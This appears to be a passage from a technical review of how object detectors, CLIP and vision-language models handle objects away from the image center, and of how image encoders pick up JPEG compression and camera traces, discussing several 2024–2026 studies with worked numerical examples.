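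On VOC, this raised GFocal's score in the outermost zone from 34.3 to 37.6 and lowered it in the innermost zone from 56.1 to 55.4. The whole-image score rose slightly, from 52.2 to 52.8. Lowering the threshold equally everywhere also raised the whole-image score but left the zone scores about as uneven as before, so the position-dependent weight was what made them more even. On the fruit dataset, the outermost zone gained almost 5 points. On COCO it gained only 0.1, and the gap between the outermost and innermost zones shrank mainly because the innermost lost 0.9.

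Even on VOC, 17.8 points of the original 21.8-point gap remained. A variant that penalizes errors near the border more heavily, instead of adding examples, works with more kinds of detector. It raised GFocal's outermost score by 2.8 points but that of DINO, a relative of DETR, by only 0.3. Zheng and colleagues attribute DINO's small gain to the fact that such detectors train with one positive example per object, which leaves few examples to rebalance.

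Another approach is to change where objects appear in the training images. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, describe a system that watches for intruding drones, which may enter the picture from any side. In their original training images, 70 percent of the objects were in a very narrow area in the middle. To spread the objects evenly, the researchers surrounded each image with copies of background and cut out a window at random. In use, the system divides each camera image into tiles that overlap by 30 or 50 percent, so that a drone at the edge of one tile should be further inside another.

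The even spread prevents the detector from learning that drones appear in the middle. If the grid experiment is a good guide, it does less to teach the detector how objects look at the edge, because moving a drone filmed in the center doesn't change how it looks. That may matter little for a small drone against the sky. The overlapping tiles restore objects that a tile's border would cut in half, but not those that the camera's frame cuts off. Belcaid and colleagues don't report accuracy by zone, so it is unclear how much either measure helped at the edge.

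## CLIP and larger vision-language models when objects leave the center

ImageNet classifiers and object detectors learn from labels that people attach to pictures or to the objects in them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned instead from 400 million pictures and their captions. Many developers have built its image encoder into larger systems, including chatbots that answer questions about pictures.

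### How CLIP compares a picture with a caption

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce lists of numbers of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP learns by contrastive training, which computes the similarity of every picture to every caption in a batch, then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less so.

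To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible answer. The similarities s₁, …, sₙ become probabilities through

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ),

where τ is about 0.01 in OpenAI's version. With such a small τ, slight differences decide the answer. If "a chair" has a similarity of 0.30 and "a pot and a chair" has 0.29, the first caption gets 73 percent and the second 27 percent.

Most versions of CLIP use a vision transformer. In each layer, the class token takes in a weighted average of what every patch and the token itself contain, using attention weights that add up to 1. After the last layer, CLIP turns only the class token into the image's embedding. If the token hasn't taken in information about a pot in the image by then, the embedding can't match a caption about the pot.

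Contrastive training doesn't guarantee that the embedding covers everything in the picture. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari et al., 2025) shows this with an idealized model in which each caption expresses d independent facts. When d is large, a true pair has a similarity of 1 and a mismatched pair has a similarity near 0. With b mismatched captions and a temperature of τ = 1, the true caption gets a probability of e/(e + b). If both encoders leave out the same few facts, the similarities and this probability hardly change, so training does almost nothing to make the encoders recover those facts. The argument doesn't predict which facts they leave out, but they could plausibly omit a pot on the floor beside a chair if captions seldom mention such things.

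### A pot on the chair or beside it

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested 17 CLIP-type models on 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset that other researchers made to test words such as "on" and "under". Each photograph shows a household object on, under, or to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. The team counted the 105 "on" photographs as centered and the other 313 as off-center. To check this, they measured the distance from each object's center to the middle of the image, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The distance averaged 0.06 for "on", 0.19 for "under", and 0.26 to 0.27 for "left" and "right".

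The models had to choose among four captions, which named the object, the furniture, both, or something unrelated. Only the caption that named both counted as correct. The results for six of the models, in percent, show how widely they differ:

| Model | Center | Off-center | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 |
| SigLIP | 97.1 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
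| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 89.5 | 33.5 | 56.0 |

B and L mean base and large networks, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The gap, the study's measure of center bias in accuracy, ranges from 17.5 to 56.0 points across all 17 models. Larger networks are usually more accurate, but their gaps aren't reliably smaller. The gap narrowed from the base to the large OpenCLIP model but widened from the base to the large EVA02 model.

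On the off-center pictures, eight of the 17 models scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. They were therefore biased toward wrong captions, presumably ones like "a chair", which CLIP chose in an example from Chew and colleagues.

### The same test without the furniture

Moving the pot from the chair to the floor changes more than its position, so the researchers also built a synthetic test called GRID. They took pictures from three datasets, one of everyday objects and animals, one of clothes, and one of food, and placed each picture on a textured background. The resulting image is divided into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each picture appears once in the central cell and once at a random place in the outer ring, at the same size. At the smallest size, it fills one cell, or 2 percent of the image.

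At that size, the four models the study gives figures for averaged 25.5 percent in the center and 22.1 percent in the outer ring. The gap is about 3.5 points, while the same models averaged a gap of 36.3 points on What'sUp.

Part of the difference comes from the low scores, since a model that is right a quarter of the time in the center has few correct answers to lose. But the models also lost a much smaller share of their correct answers, 13 percent on GRID compared with 47 percent on What'sUp. Distance can't explain this either, because cells in GRID's outer ring average 0.35 of the diagonal from the middle, further than the objects in What'sUp.

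The two tests also rank the models differently. Of the four models, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the largest gap on What'sUp and the smallest on GRID, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the smallest gap on What'sUp and the largest on GRID. If both tests mainly measured sensitivity to position, we would expect similar rankings.

Something other than position must therefore contribute to the What'sUp result. A table can hide part of an object beneath it, but this occlusion is not the main cause. When Chew and colleagues repeated the comparison for the four models without the "under" pictures, the gaps ranged from 13.8 to 57.7 points, compared with 17.5 to 55.2 before.

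A second object, especially a large one, is a more likely explanation. Abbasi and colleagues used 3D software to make images with one large object and three small ones, and compared each image's embedding with embeddings of single-object images. For OpenAI's CLIP, the closest match was the large object 65 percent of the time and each of the small ones between 9 and 17 percent of the time. For a version trained on the public dataset LAION, it was the large object 85 percent of the time. The class token also attended more to the large object, which they attribute to the object covering more patches.

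In What'sUp, the furniture is usually the larger object. When the pot stands on the chair, both are near the middle of the image, and a class token that draws on the chair's surroundings will pick up the pot as well. When the pot stands on the floor, it is further from both the middle and the chair. The study did not test photographs cropped to put the pot in the middle and the chair at the side, which could separate the effect of position from that of size. If CLIP's answer were then "a pot", position would be the main cause. If it were still "a chair", the cause would more likely be size.

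The order in which a caption names objects also affects CLIP's answers. In another test by Abbasi and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one in which an absent object replaced a real one. It was right 99.6 percent of the time when the largest object came first in the correct caption and the absent object came first in the wrong one, but only 52.2 percent of the time when each came last. Wording alone can't create the What'sUp gap, because centered and off-center pictures have the same kinds of caption. But "a chair and a pot" might get a different score from "a pot and a chair".

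### What the embedding contains

Chew and colleagues propose that the encoder registers off-center objects, and that their traces disappear when the class token combines the patches into one embedding. Their first piece of evidence comes from SpLiCE, a method that rewrites an image's embedding as a mixture of words. Let x be the embedding, and let C be a table whose columns are the text embeddings of many words. SpLiCE looks for a list of weights w, none of them negative, that solves

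min over w of ‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

The first term measures how far the mixture of words is from the embedding. The second adds up the weights and multiplies them by 2λ, so each word in the mixture adds a penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, which leaves a short list of words.

For a photograph of a dog on a table, with the dog at the center, the words with the highest weights are "table" (0.121), "desk" (0.035) and "dog" (0.034), and "puppy" is a little further down the list. When the dog is at the edge, "table" rises to 0.145, and neither "dog" nor "puppy" is among the top eight words. Other examples followed the same pattern. In GRID pictures too, the weight of the correct word fell as the object moved outward.

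The embedding can still contain information about the dog when the weight for "dog" is zero. Suppose the arrow for "dog" has length 1 and is at right angles to the arrows for all other words, and let a be its similarity to the embedding. The best weight w then minimizes (w − a)² + 2λw, so it is a − λ if a is larger than λ and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.20, a similarity of 0.23 gives a weight of 0.03, but a similarity of 0.19 gives zero, so "dog" would disappear from the list after its similarity fell by less than a fifth. A linear probe that distinguishes pictures with an off-center dog from pictures without one would be a better test of whether the information is gone.

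The second piece of evidence is a set of attention maps, which show how much weight each patch gets in the last layer. In one photograph, the class token attends mostly to a table in the middle, while some other patches attend to a bottle and a wall socket. Chew and colleagues conclude that the encoder has information about the bottle and the socket but the class token doesn't collect it. The table is also the largest object, so the map could reflect a bias toward large objects as easily as a bias toward the center. Maps averaged over GRID pictures, which contain only one object of fixed size, could distinguish the two.

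Loss at the class token can't fully explain the accuracy gaps in the CLIP family, because the study also found gaps in models without a class token. The study does not establish the cause in those models.

### Two repairs as tests of the explanation

If the explanation is right, changing how the class token collects information should help most with off-center objects. The method that Chew and colleagues call attention redistribution does this in the last layer, without retraining. Let A₀₀ be the weight that the class token gives itself and A₀ⱼ the weight it gives patch j. The method sets A₀₀ to zero and scales the other weights so that they add up to 1 again:

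Ã₀ⱼ = A₀ⱼ / Σₖ A₀ₖ, where k runs over the patches.

Suppose the token places a weight of 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the patches that show a table and 0.1 on the patches that show a dog. After the change, the table patches get 0.75 and the dog patches get 0.25. The weight on the dog patches has grown, but the table patches still get three times as much.

The method therefore makes the class token depend less on what it gathered in earlier layers and more on what the patches contain in the last layer. Despite its name, it doesn't move attention from the center toward the edge. If the method improves results, that suggests the class token had lost information by the last layer, but it doesn't confirm that the last layer's concentration on the center was the problem.

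The study tried the method on the same four models. These are their average scores in percent:

| Test | Center | Off-center | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, original | 77.6 | 41.3 | 36.3 |
| What'sUp, redistributed | 82.2 | 50.2 | 32.0 |
| GRID, original | 25.5 | 22.1 | 3.45 |
| GRID, redistributed | 26.0 | 22.7 | 3.43 |

On What'sUp, off-center accuracy rose by 8.9 points, mostly because the two ViT-B/32 models gained 17.3 and 14.7 points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gained only 0.6. Accuracy on the centered pictures rose about half as much, so the gap shrank by only 4.3 points. On GRID, both scores rose by about half a point and the gap stayed the same.

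The GRID result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method repairs a center bias, because such a repair should help more in the outer ring than in the center. The results fit better with the idea that the method helps CLIP notice a second, smaller object, since What'sUp requires this and GRID does not. The small gap on GRID would then be a separate effect of position, and the study hasn't found its cause.

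The other repair, visual prompting, can be used with all 17 models. The researchers used the detector Grounding DINO to find the objects in each picture and drew red boxes around them. Earlier work had shown that a red circle draws CLIP's attention to whatever is inside it. On What'sUp, off-center accuracy rose by an average of 7.7 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 40 points for the EVA02 model in the table to a loss of 10 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

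The average gap fell from 37 to 22 points, but nearly half of this reduction came from accuracy on the centered pictures dropping from 70 to 63 percent. On GRID, the boxes lowered accuracy in both positions and widened the gap from 3.45 to 4.80 points, perhaps because a red outline hides part of such a small object. The method also depends on the detector finding the object, and detectors also do worse near the edge.

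### Whether centered training photographs are the cause

Chew and colleagues compare CLIP's behavior with photographer bias and with people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture. They did not retrain any model on differently framed photographs, so the study doesn't show that centered training pictures caused the gap. They suggest stronger augmentation during training as future work.

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, argue against the training-data explanation. They divided each picture into seven segments, which appear to be horizontal strips, since the paper describes the outer ones as the top and bottom. They kept one segment, replaced the rest with CLIP's average color, moved the remaining segment through all seven positions, and measured how often CLIP still found the right caption.

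When each strip stayed where it was, the middle ones were the most useful for finding the caption, as one would expect if photographers center their subjects. But when the strips were moved, five of the seven worked best at the top or bottom with Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions. OpenAI's own models showed a similar pattern, while SigLIP mostly favored the top. Wu and Albreiki reason that if a model learned to favor the positions where information usually is, it should favor the middle.

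This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but some of the advantage of strips at the top and bottom may come from having one fewer artificial border. They have plain color on only one side, while a strip in the middle has it both above and below. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 also did better with a strip in its original place than in most other places, which suggests that it had learned where things usually are, such as sky at the top.

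A ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet pictures gave stable results wherever the segment was, while CLIP's ResNet-50 clearly favored the beginning and end. Image-caption training therefore seems to create or strengthen the effect, though the two networks were also trained on different pictures.

Wu and Albreiki ran the kind of retraining experiment on captions that is missing for pictures. Long-CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to the beginning of a caption, which is also where people tend to put the most important information. Moving the first part of a caption to the end lowered the share of correct matches from 58.1 to 27.8 percent. They then retrained the model on captions with their sentences in random order, and the same move lowered the share only from 58.1 to 38.2 percent. The order in which people write therefore caused about a third of the drop, and something else caused the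 rest. The equivalent experiment for framing would be to train CLIP on the same pictures with the subjects spread over the frame.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Larger vision-language models connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network called the projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the patches row by row, then the user's question, and produces an answer.

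Not all vision-language models favor the center of the image. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces V2R-Bench, which varies the position, size, rotation and background of objects. The paper tests 21 models on this benchmark and reports that accuracy is higher toward the edges than in the middle. The supporting figures cover seven of the models on two tasks: naming an object from 90 classes and giving the direction of an arrow.

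The arrow task provides better evidence about the effect of position. All seven models did better in the surrounding area than in the middle, by 1.0 to 8.7 points. Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, for example, was right 35.9 percent of the time in the surrounding area and 27.2 percent in the middle, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. In the object task, no model exceeded 7.1 percent in either area, and for four of the seven the areas differed by less than 0.1 points. Such low scores suggest that the pictures or the scoring were unusually hard, and they are weak evidence about position.

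*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) used simpler pictures, and the models did much better on them. Four shapes, six colors and three surface finishes gave 72 objects. Each picture showed one object in one cell of a 9-by-9 grid, and every object appeared in every cell, for a total of 5,832 pictures. A difference between cells must therefore come from position. The models chose answers from a list, and the researchers shuffled the list so that its order could not favor any answer.

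The patterns differed between models and between questions to the same model. LLaVA-NeXT with 13 billion parameters recognized shapes least often in the two top corners (83 and 90 percent) and almost perfectly in the lower part of the picture. On whether the surface was matte or glossy, its accuracy reached 81 percent near the center and fell to 45 percent toward the corners. Molmo, another model built on CLIP's encoder, recognized shapes almost everywhere except in the top right corner. Its answers about surface finish were more accurate near the center and less accurate on the right. Qwen2-VL recognized 99 percent of the colors, and most of its weakest cells were in the bottom row.

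An auditor who asked LLaVA-NeXT only about surface finish would report a center bias in its accuracy, while one who asked only about shape would report lower accuracy for objects at the top of the image. Easy questions can also hide differences between positions, because a model that answers nearly all of them correctly will have similar accuracy everywhere in the image.

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Balance*, used whole pictures instead of single objects. They arranged nine pictures in a 3-by-3 grid and asked whether any of them matched a caption. They did this for 10,000 captions and moved the matching picture through all nine positions. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, with the matching picture in the center and elsewhere:

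| Model | Center | Average of other eight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 8 billion | 69.8 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84.4 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 81.7 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 84.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 65.9 | 71.4 | 65.9 | 77.8 |

The center was better than average for two of the models and worse for the other two. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-1.6 are closely related, yet the center was above average for one and tied for last for the other. The newer Qwen2.5-VL varied by only about four points. Most of the models in these three studies are small open ones from 2025 or earlier, so their patterns may not carry over to current systems.

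### Where the language model comes in

Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to the language model. They pasted a picture in each of the nine positions on a white background and compared the projector's output with the language model's representation of the caption. The similarity hardly changed with position, so they ruled out the encoder as the cause. Because this test used a single picture with nothing around it, it doesn't show that the encoder treats positions equally when an image contains several objects.

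In the first version of the paper, the suspected cause was the language model's position encoding. These models mostly use rotary embeddings, so the strength of the connection between two items depends on how far apart they are in the sequence. In a picture of 24 by 24 patches, the top left patch is 576 places before the question's first word, and the bottom right patch is one place before it. Giving all patches the same position number, without retraining, raised LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy from 65.0 to 96.4 percent and cut the variance between positions from 54.9 to 0.02. The same change slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, from 82.5 to 81.3 percent, and slightly raised its variance.

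The change may have produced LLaVA-NeXT's large improvement by making the model more likely to answer "yes" as well as better at using the picture. As the paper describes the test, one of the nine pictures always matches the caption, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 percent at every position.

A later version of the paper attributes the problem to causal attention instead. In a language model, each item can draw only on the items before it, so the top left patch gets no information from the rest of the picture, while the bottom right patch can draw on all of it. The researchers added a portion of the picture's average representation to every patch and trained the models briefly on 10,000 examples. The average accuracy of the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, rose from 70.1 to 86.1 percent, and its variance fell from 0.95 to 0.12. *Identifying and Mitigating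 Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) also points to causal attention. When a user supplies several pictures, accuracy depends on their order, but it varied less when the pictures could attend to each other in both directions or not at all.

Fan and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the earlier parts of the system. Linear probes recovered an arrow's direction 82.6 percent of the time from the output of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, but only 11.7 percent of the time after the projector. Probe accuracy did not fall at this step in Qwen2-VL, whose encoder and language model were trained together. The encoder probes also showed position patterns similar to those of the complete models, which conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the encoder is stable.

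They also trained a model on some of their test pictures, which improved its scores but did not make it more consistent across positions. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the architecture rather than the data. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they also write that they probably had too few training examples to cover the variations.

Work on how these models locate objects could reconcile some of these findings. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used linear classifiers to identify each patch's position at each layer. The classifiers succeeded in the encoder's early layers but mostly failed in its last ones. In the language model, their accuracy started low and then rose considerably, peaking around layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA model and layer 7 in InternVL3.5. Strong signals from the four corners survive the projector,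 and the language model apparently uses them to determine where rows begin and end. Rebuilding the layout this way can introduce position effects that the encoder didn't have.

The encoder's position signals still matter for some questions. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that editing the encoder's position embeddings was enough to change most answers about left and right in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. But when the models made mistakes about left and right or up and down, they usually gave the same answer whichever of the two objects the question was about. In one benchmark, 64 percent of the wrong answers matched the model's answer for a blank image. So an error that depends on location may not come from how the model processes the picture.

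### How CLIP can favor the center when models built on it do not

A vision-language model can use CLIP's image encoder without showing the gap that Chew and colleagues measured, because it uses a different part of the encoder's output. CLIP compares captions with the class token alone. The language model receives the patch tokens, and the attention maps suggest that these still carry information about the bottle and the socket. It can also select patches based on the question, whereas CLIP's class token summarizes the image independently of the question.

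Results from Rizzoli and colleagues fit this account. CLIP recognized an object's shape 95 percent of the time, but it picked the correct caption for the object's location from nine options only 14 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, which use the same encoder, reached between 42 and 62 percent. Their additional training may account for some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't prove that the information was already in CLIP's patches.

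The tests also differ in that What'sUp requires a model to report a small object as well as a large one, while the pictures in CIVET contain a single object on a plain background. Researchers could give the What'sUp photographs to CLIP and to a vision-language model that uses the same frozen encoder to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

If the park service searches its archive by comparing the caption "a deer" with CLIP's embeddings, it may not find a photograph with a deer at the edge and a large truck in the middle. A chatbot built on the same encoder might find that deer when asked but miss one somewhere else, so the service would have to test the search tool and the chatbot separately.

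## Camera and compression traces in image representations

The study of CLIP's weakness with off-center objects didn't retrain the model on differently framed photographs, so it couldn't establish whether photographers' habits were the cause. Researchers can easily recompress millions of photographs with little effect on what they show, but moving the subject in each one is hard because something has to fill the space it leaves. They can therefore train a network on photographs that follow a chosen compression convention and compare it with a network trained without that convention.

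JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by rounding away fine detail. A quality setting controls how coarsely it rounds, and another, chroma subsampling, controls whether it stores color at a lower resolution than brightness. At high quality, people rarely notice the difference, but the rounding changes the pixel values in a regular way that a network can detect. Cameras also leave regular patterns, such as the lens traces that can reveal that an image was cropped.

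### What encoders retain about processing and cameras

Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders in three groups: supervised encoders trained on ImageNet's labels, self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 trained on images alone, and CLIP-type encoders trained on images and their captions. They froze each encoder and trained linear probes to identify how an image had been processed or captured.

For the processing tests, each ImageNet picture was saved with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random: quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced color resolution. Probes on the best CLIP-type encoders identified the setting more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. They were also more than 80 percent accurate at identifying which of three levels of sharpening or three of resizing had been used, where guessing gives 33 percent. The interpolation method used to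 resize a picture, one of four, was the hardest to identify. Self-supervised encoders generally contained the least information about processing.

Nobody can change which camera took a photograph, so the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files still recorded the camera and its settings. The collection, FlickrExif, covers January 2000 to August 2024 and includes at most ten pictures per photographer per month. No photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets of a probe.

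Even so, a probe might identify the settings from what a picture shows. Ramos and colleagues explain in their summary that photographers often raise the ISO speed, the sensor's sensitivity to light, at night. A probe could then score well on ISO speed just by recognizing night scenes. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95 percent of each picture, leaving a narrow frame. On a 224-pixel image, this frame is about three pixels wide if the percentage refers to area. The encoders could then no longer recognize ImageNet's classes.

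Even with the mask, probes choosing among nine camera manufacturers were right more than 20 percent of the time with every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30 percent with some, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The scores were higher without the mask, which suggests that the content of the pictures gives clues about the camera. The mask probably hides such clues better for the manufacturer than for ISO speed, because a frame of dark pixels still suggests a night scene.

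In the conference version of the paper, Ramos and colleagues masked 90 percent of each image and found that self-supervised encoders contained much less information about cameras than most CLIP-type encoders. However, center cropping may have removed part of the visible frame for some encoders but not for others. The updated version uses the same crop for all encoders and applies the mask after cropping. In this test, the differences between the groups were smaller, and a self-supervised encoder came first in some settings.

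A probe can find information that has little effect on the representation as a whole, so the researchers also checked which photographs lie closest together in the representation. With a large version of CLIP, 70 percent of a photograph's ten nearest neighbors came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The share was 59 percent for SigLIP and between 53 and 58 percent for four encoders trained without captions. Chance would give 50 percent if both types are equally common. These photographs were not masked, so some of CLIP's 70 percent may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

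### When a shared trace helps or hurts recognition

PairCams, a smaller dataset, removes the differences in content. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, from the same angle and without flash, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder's task is to retrieve one photograph of a pair from a collection, given the other.

Suppose an encoder is given a smartphone picture of a mug and has to find an older camera's picture of the same mug. If all the other pictures in the collection also come from older cameras, the type of camera gives none of the candidates an advantage. If they come from smartphones, every wrong answer shares a trace with the query that the correct answer lacks. All the encoders did worse in the second case, and the CLIP-type ones dropped the most. An encoder that was almost perfect when the other pictures came from older cameras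 could fall below 85 percent when they came from smartphones.

Since the pairs show the same things, content can't explain this result. But two cameras, an iPhone XR and a Canon IXY 630, took 40 percent of the pictures, so the result may partly depend on how those two differ. Some of the older cameras date from 2004 to 2008, and people might also notice that their pictures look different.

Compression allows a stricter test because the researchers could assign any setting to any picture. They classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbors among the training images, using ten neighbors for ImageNet. Suppose the test image is a cat saved at quality 75. In the helpful condition, the training images of cats are saved at quality 75 and all other training images at 95. In the harmful condition, these settings are swapped. Each test image therefore required a different training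 set.

The similarity of two pictures depends on both their content and their compression. Suppose that sharing a class raises similarity by 0.10 on average and sharing a compression setting raises it by 0.05. If all pictures have the same setting, a picture of a cat is on average 0.10 more similar to other cat pictures than to the rest. This lead grows to 0.15 in the helpful condition, where only the other cat pictures share its setting, and shrinks to 0.05 in the harmful condition, where only the non-cat pictures do. Because individual pictures vary, a smaller lead means that more of the ten nearest pictures are not cats.

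For one test image and a CLIP-type encoder, four of the ten nearest neighbors belonged to the correct class when all images had the same compression. This rose to eight in the helpful condition and fell to two in the harmful one. This example uses one of the most affected encoders and is not an average. Across encoders, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method hardly mattered. CLIP-type encoders were again the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least.

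A common robustness test would have missed most of this. When all the training images had one setting and the test image had another, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. In the example, every picture loses the same 0.05, so their order doesn't change. Assigning settings at random also made little difference. Large effects appeared only when compression varied with the class, which could happen if all the wolf pictures in an archive came from one website that compresses heavily.

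### Measuring how closely class and compression go together

Stojnić and colleagues hypothesize that encoders learn these traces because some classes in the training data appear with certain settings more often than other classes do, so a network that learns to predict the class benefits from detecting the setting. They measured these associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible one.

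Take 200 hypothetical photographs of dogs and boats:

| | Heavy compression | Light compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Boats | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If class and compression were unrelated, each of the four cells would be expected to hold 100 × 100 / 200 = 50 photographs. The chi-squared statistic adds up how far the observed counts O are from these expected counts E:

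χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 4 × 10² / 50 = 8.

Cramér's V adjusts this for the number of photographs n and the size of the table, which has r rows and c columns:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1))) = √(8 / (200 × 1)) = 0.2.

If every dog picture had heavy compression and every boat picture had light compression, χ² would be 200 and V would be 1.

For JPEG settings and classes, V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 classes. In the small table, a V of 0.047 would mean a split of about 52 to 48 instead of 60 to 40. Stojnić and colleagues say the values are low and hard to interpret by themselves, so they rely on comparing the two datasets.

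Even this comparison needs some care, because random variation makes V positive when there is no association. With more classes than settings, the V expected by chance is about √((k − 1)/n) for k classes and n pictures. That is about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, so a good part of both values could be chance if the researchers didn't correct for it. Subtracting each squared chance value from the corresponding V² still leaves a stronger association in ImageNet-21k.

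Stojnić and colleagues compared four kinds of network, each with one version trained on each dataset. In every case, the ImageNet-21k version contained more information about metadata, and metadata interfered more with its recognition. Here they measured interference as the difference in accuracy between the helpful and harmful conditions. However, the two datasets also differ in size and number of classes, and the training methods weren't quite identical, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

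### Tying compression settings to classes

The researchers therefore manipulated the association directly. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels from 75 to 95 with two kinds of chroma subsampling, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and otherwise one of the 22 at random. At p = 50 percent, about 52 percent of a class's images have its setting, because the random draw sometimes picks that setting too. Cramér's V roughly equals p, so it is about 0.1 at 10 percent and 0.8 at 80 percent.

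With 1,000 classes and 22 settings, about 45 classes share each setting. Even at p = 100 percent, a network that uses only the setting can predict the class correctly about 2 percent of the time. But the setting narrows the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45, so the network has much less to learn from the image content.

A separate ResNet-50 learned from each version of the data. As p rose, a linear probe became better at predicting the JPEG setting from the network's representation. At p = 0, the probe did little better than chance, and worse than a probe on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Probes for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture (the size of the lens opening) also improved as p rose, although none of these had been tied to the classes. The networks apparently learned to preserve fine pixel-level detail in general.

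Interference also rose with p. Weak associations did not noticeably reduce recognition of ordinary test images, but strong ones reduced it considerably. In a plot of two classes, the network trained at p = 100 percent mixed the classes almost completely and grouped their images by compression.

Two vision transformers showed the same pattern, as did a ResNet-50 trained on images whose size, rather than compression, depended on their class. Tying a setting completely to some classes and leaving it random in the others seemed to have a stronger effect than tying it partially to every class. A dataset in which a few classes come from unusual sources may therefore cause more trouble than you would expect from its overall V.

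This is much better evidence than the comparison of the two ImageNet versions, since the photographs, labels and training method stayed the same. It shows that tying a capture convention to the label can cause a network to encode and use that convention. It is weaker evidence that the small association in the original ImageNet explains the sensitivity of ordinary networks. At p = 0, every class contains all 22 settings equally, so the network also learns from the training images that compression doesn't matter. The original images weren't deliberately varied in this way. The difference between the two networks could come from this variety as well as from the missing association.

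Whatever the training data, probes could already identify the compression setting accurately after the second of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. In the last blocks, their accuracy fell for the network trained on original ImageNet pictures but kept rising when the training data contained a strong association. Early detection of compression is therefore normal, and the association affects whether the network discards that information before it makes its prediction.

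### Why a matching test set rewards the shortcut

Stojnić and colleagues tested each network on the original ImageNet test images and on a copy recompressed by the same rule as the network's training images. As p rose, accuracy fell on the original images but rose on the recompressed ones.

For example, on the 200 photographs of dogs and boats, a program that ignores the content and answers "dog" for heavy compression and "boat" for light compression correctly labels 60 dogs and 60 boats, or 60 percent of the photographs. It gets the same score on any new set with the same split of compression levels between the classes. If compression is unrelated to the class, its score drops to 50 percent. The 10-point difference measures how much the test set's compression helps the program, not how well the program recognizes dogs or boats.

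Developers usually set aside part of their own collection as a test set, so the test set has the same associations as the training images. A developer who chose among the networks in this experiment by their accuracy on the matching test set would favor the ones that depended most on compression and did worst on the original pictures.

### Camera settings in captioned web photographs

To see whether camera settings have a similar effect on training with captions, Stojnić and colleagues used the 40 million LAION images that still had camera metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and used the topics as classes. They defined a setting as a combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO speed.

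They could not give a photograph a different camera, so they varied the association by choosing which photographs to include. The baseline subset was a random sample. For the stronger association, they took only photographs from the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings. For the weaker one, they reduced all topics within a combination to the size of the smallest. Each subset had 6.4 million images, and they trained a ResNet-50 on each with CLIP's contrastive method:

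| Subset | Cramér's V | Interference from camera type | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.396 | Highest | Worst |
| Baseline | 0.255 | Between the others | Between the others |
| Weaker | 0.166 | Usually lowest | Best |

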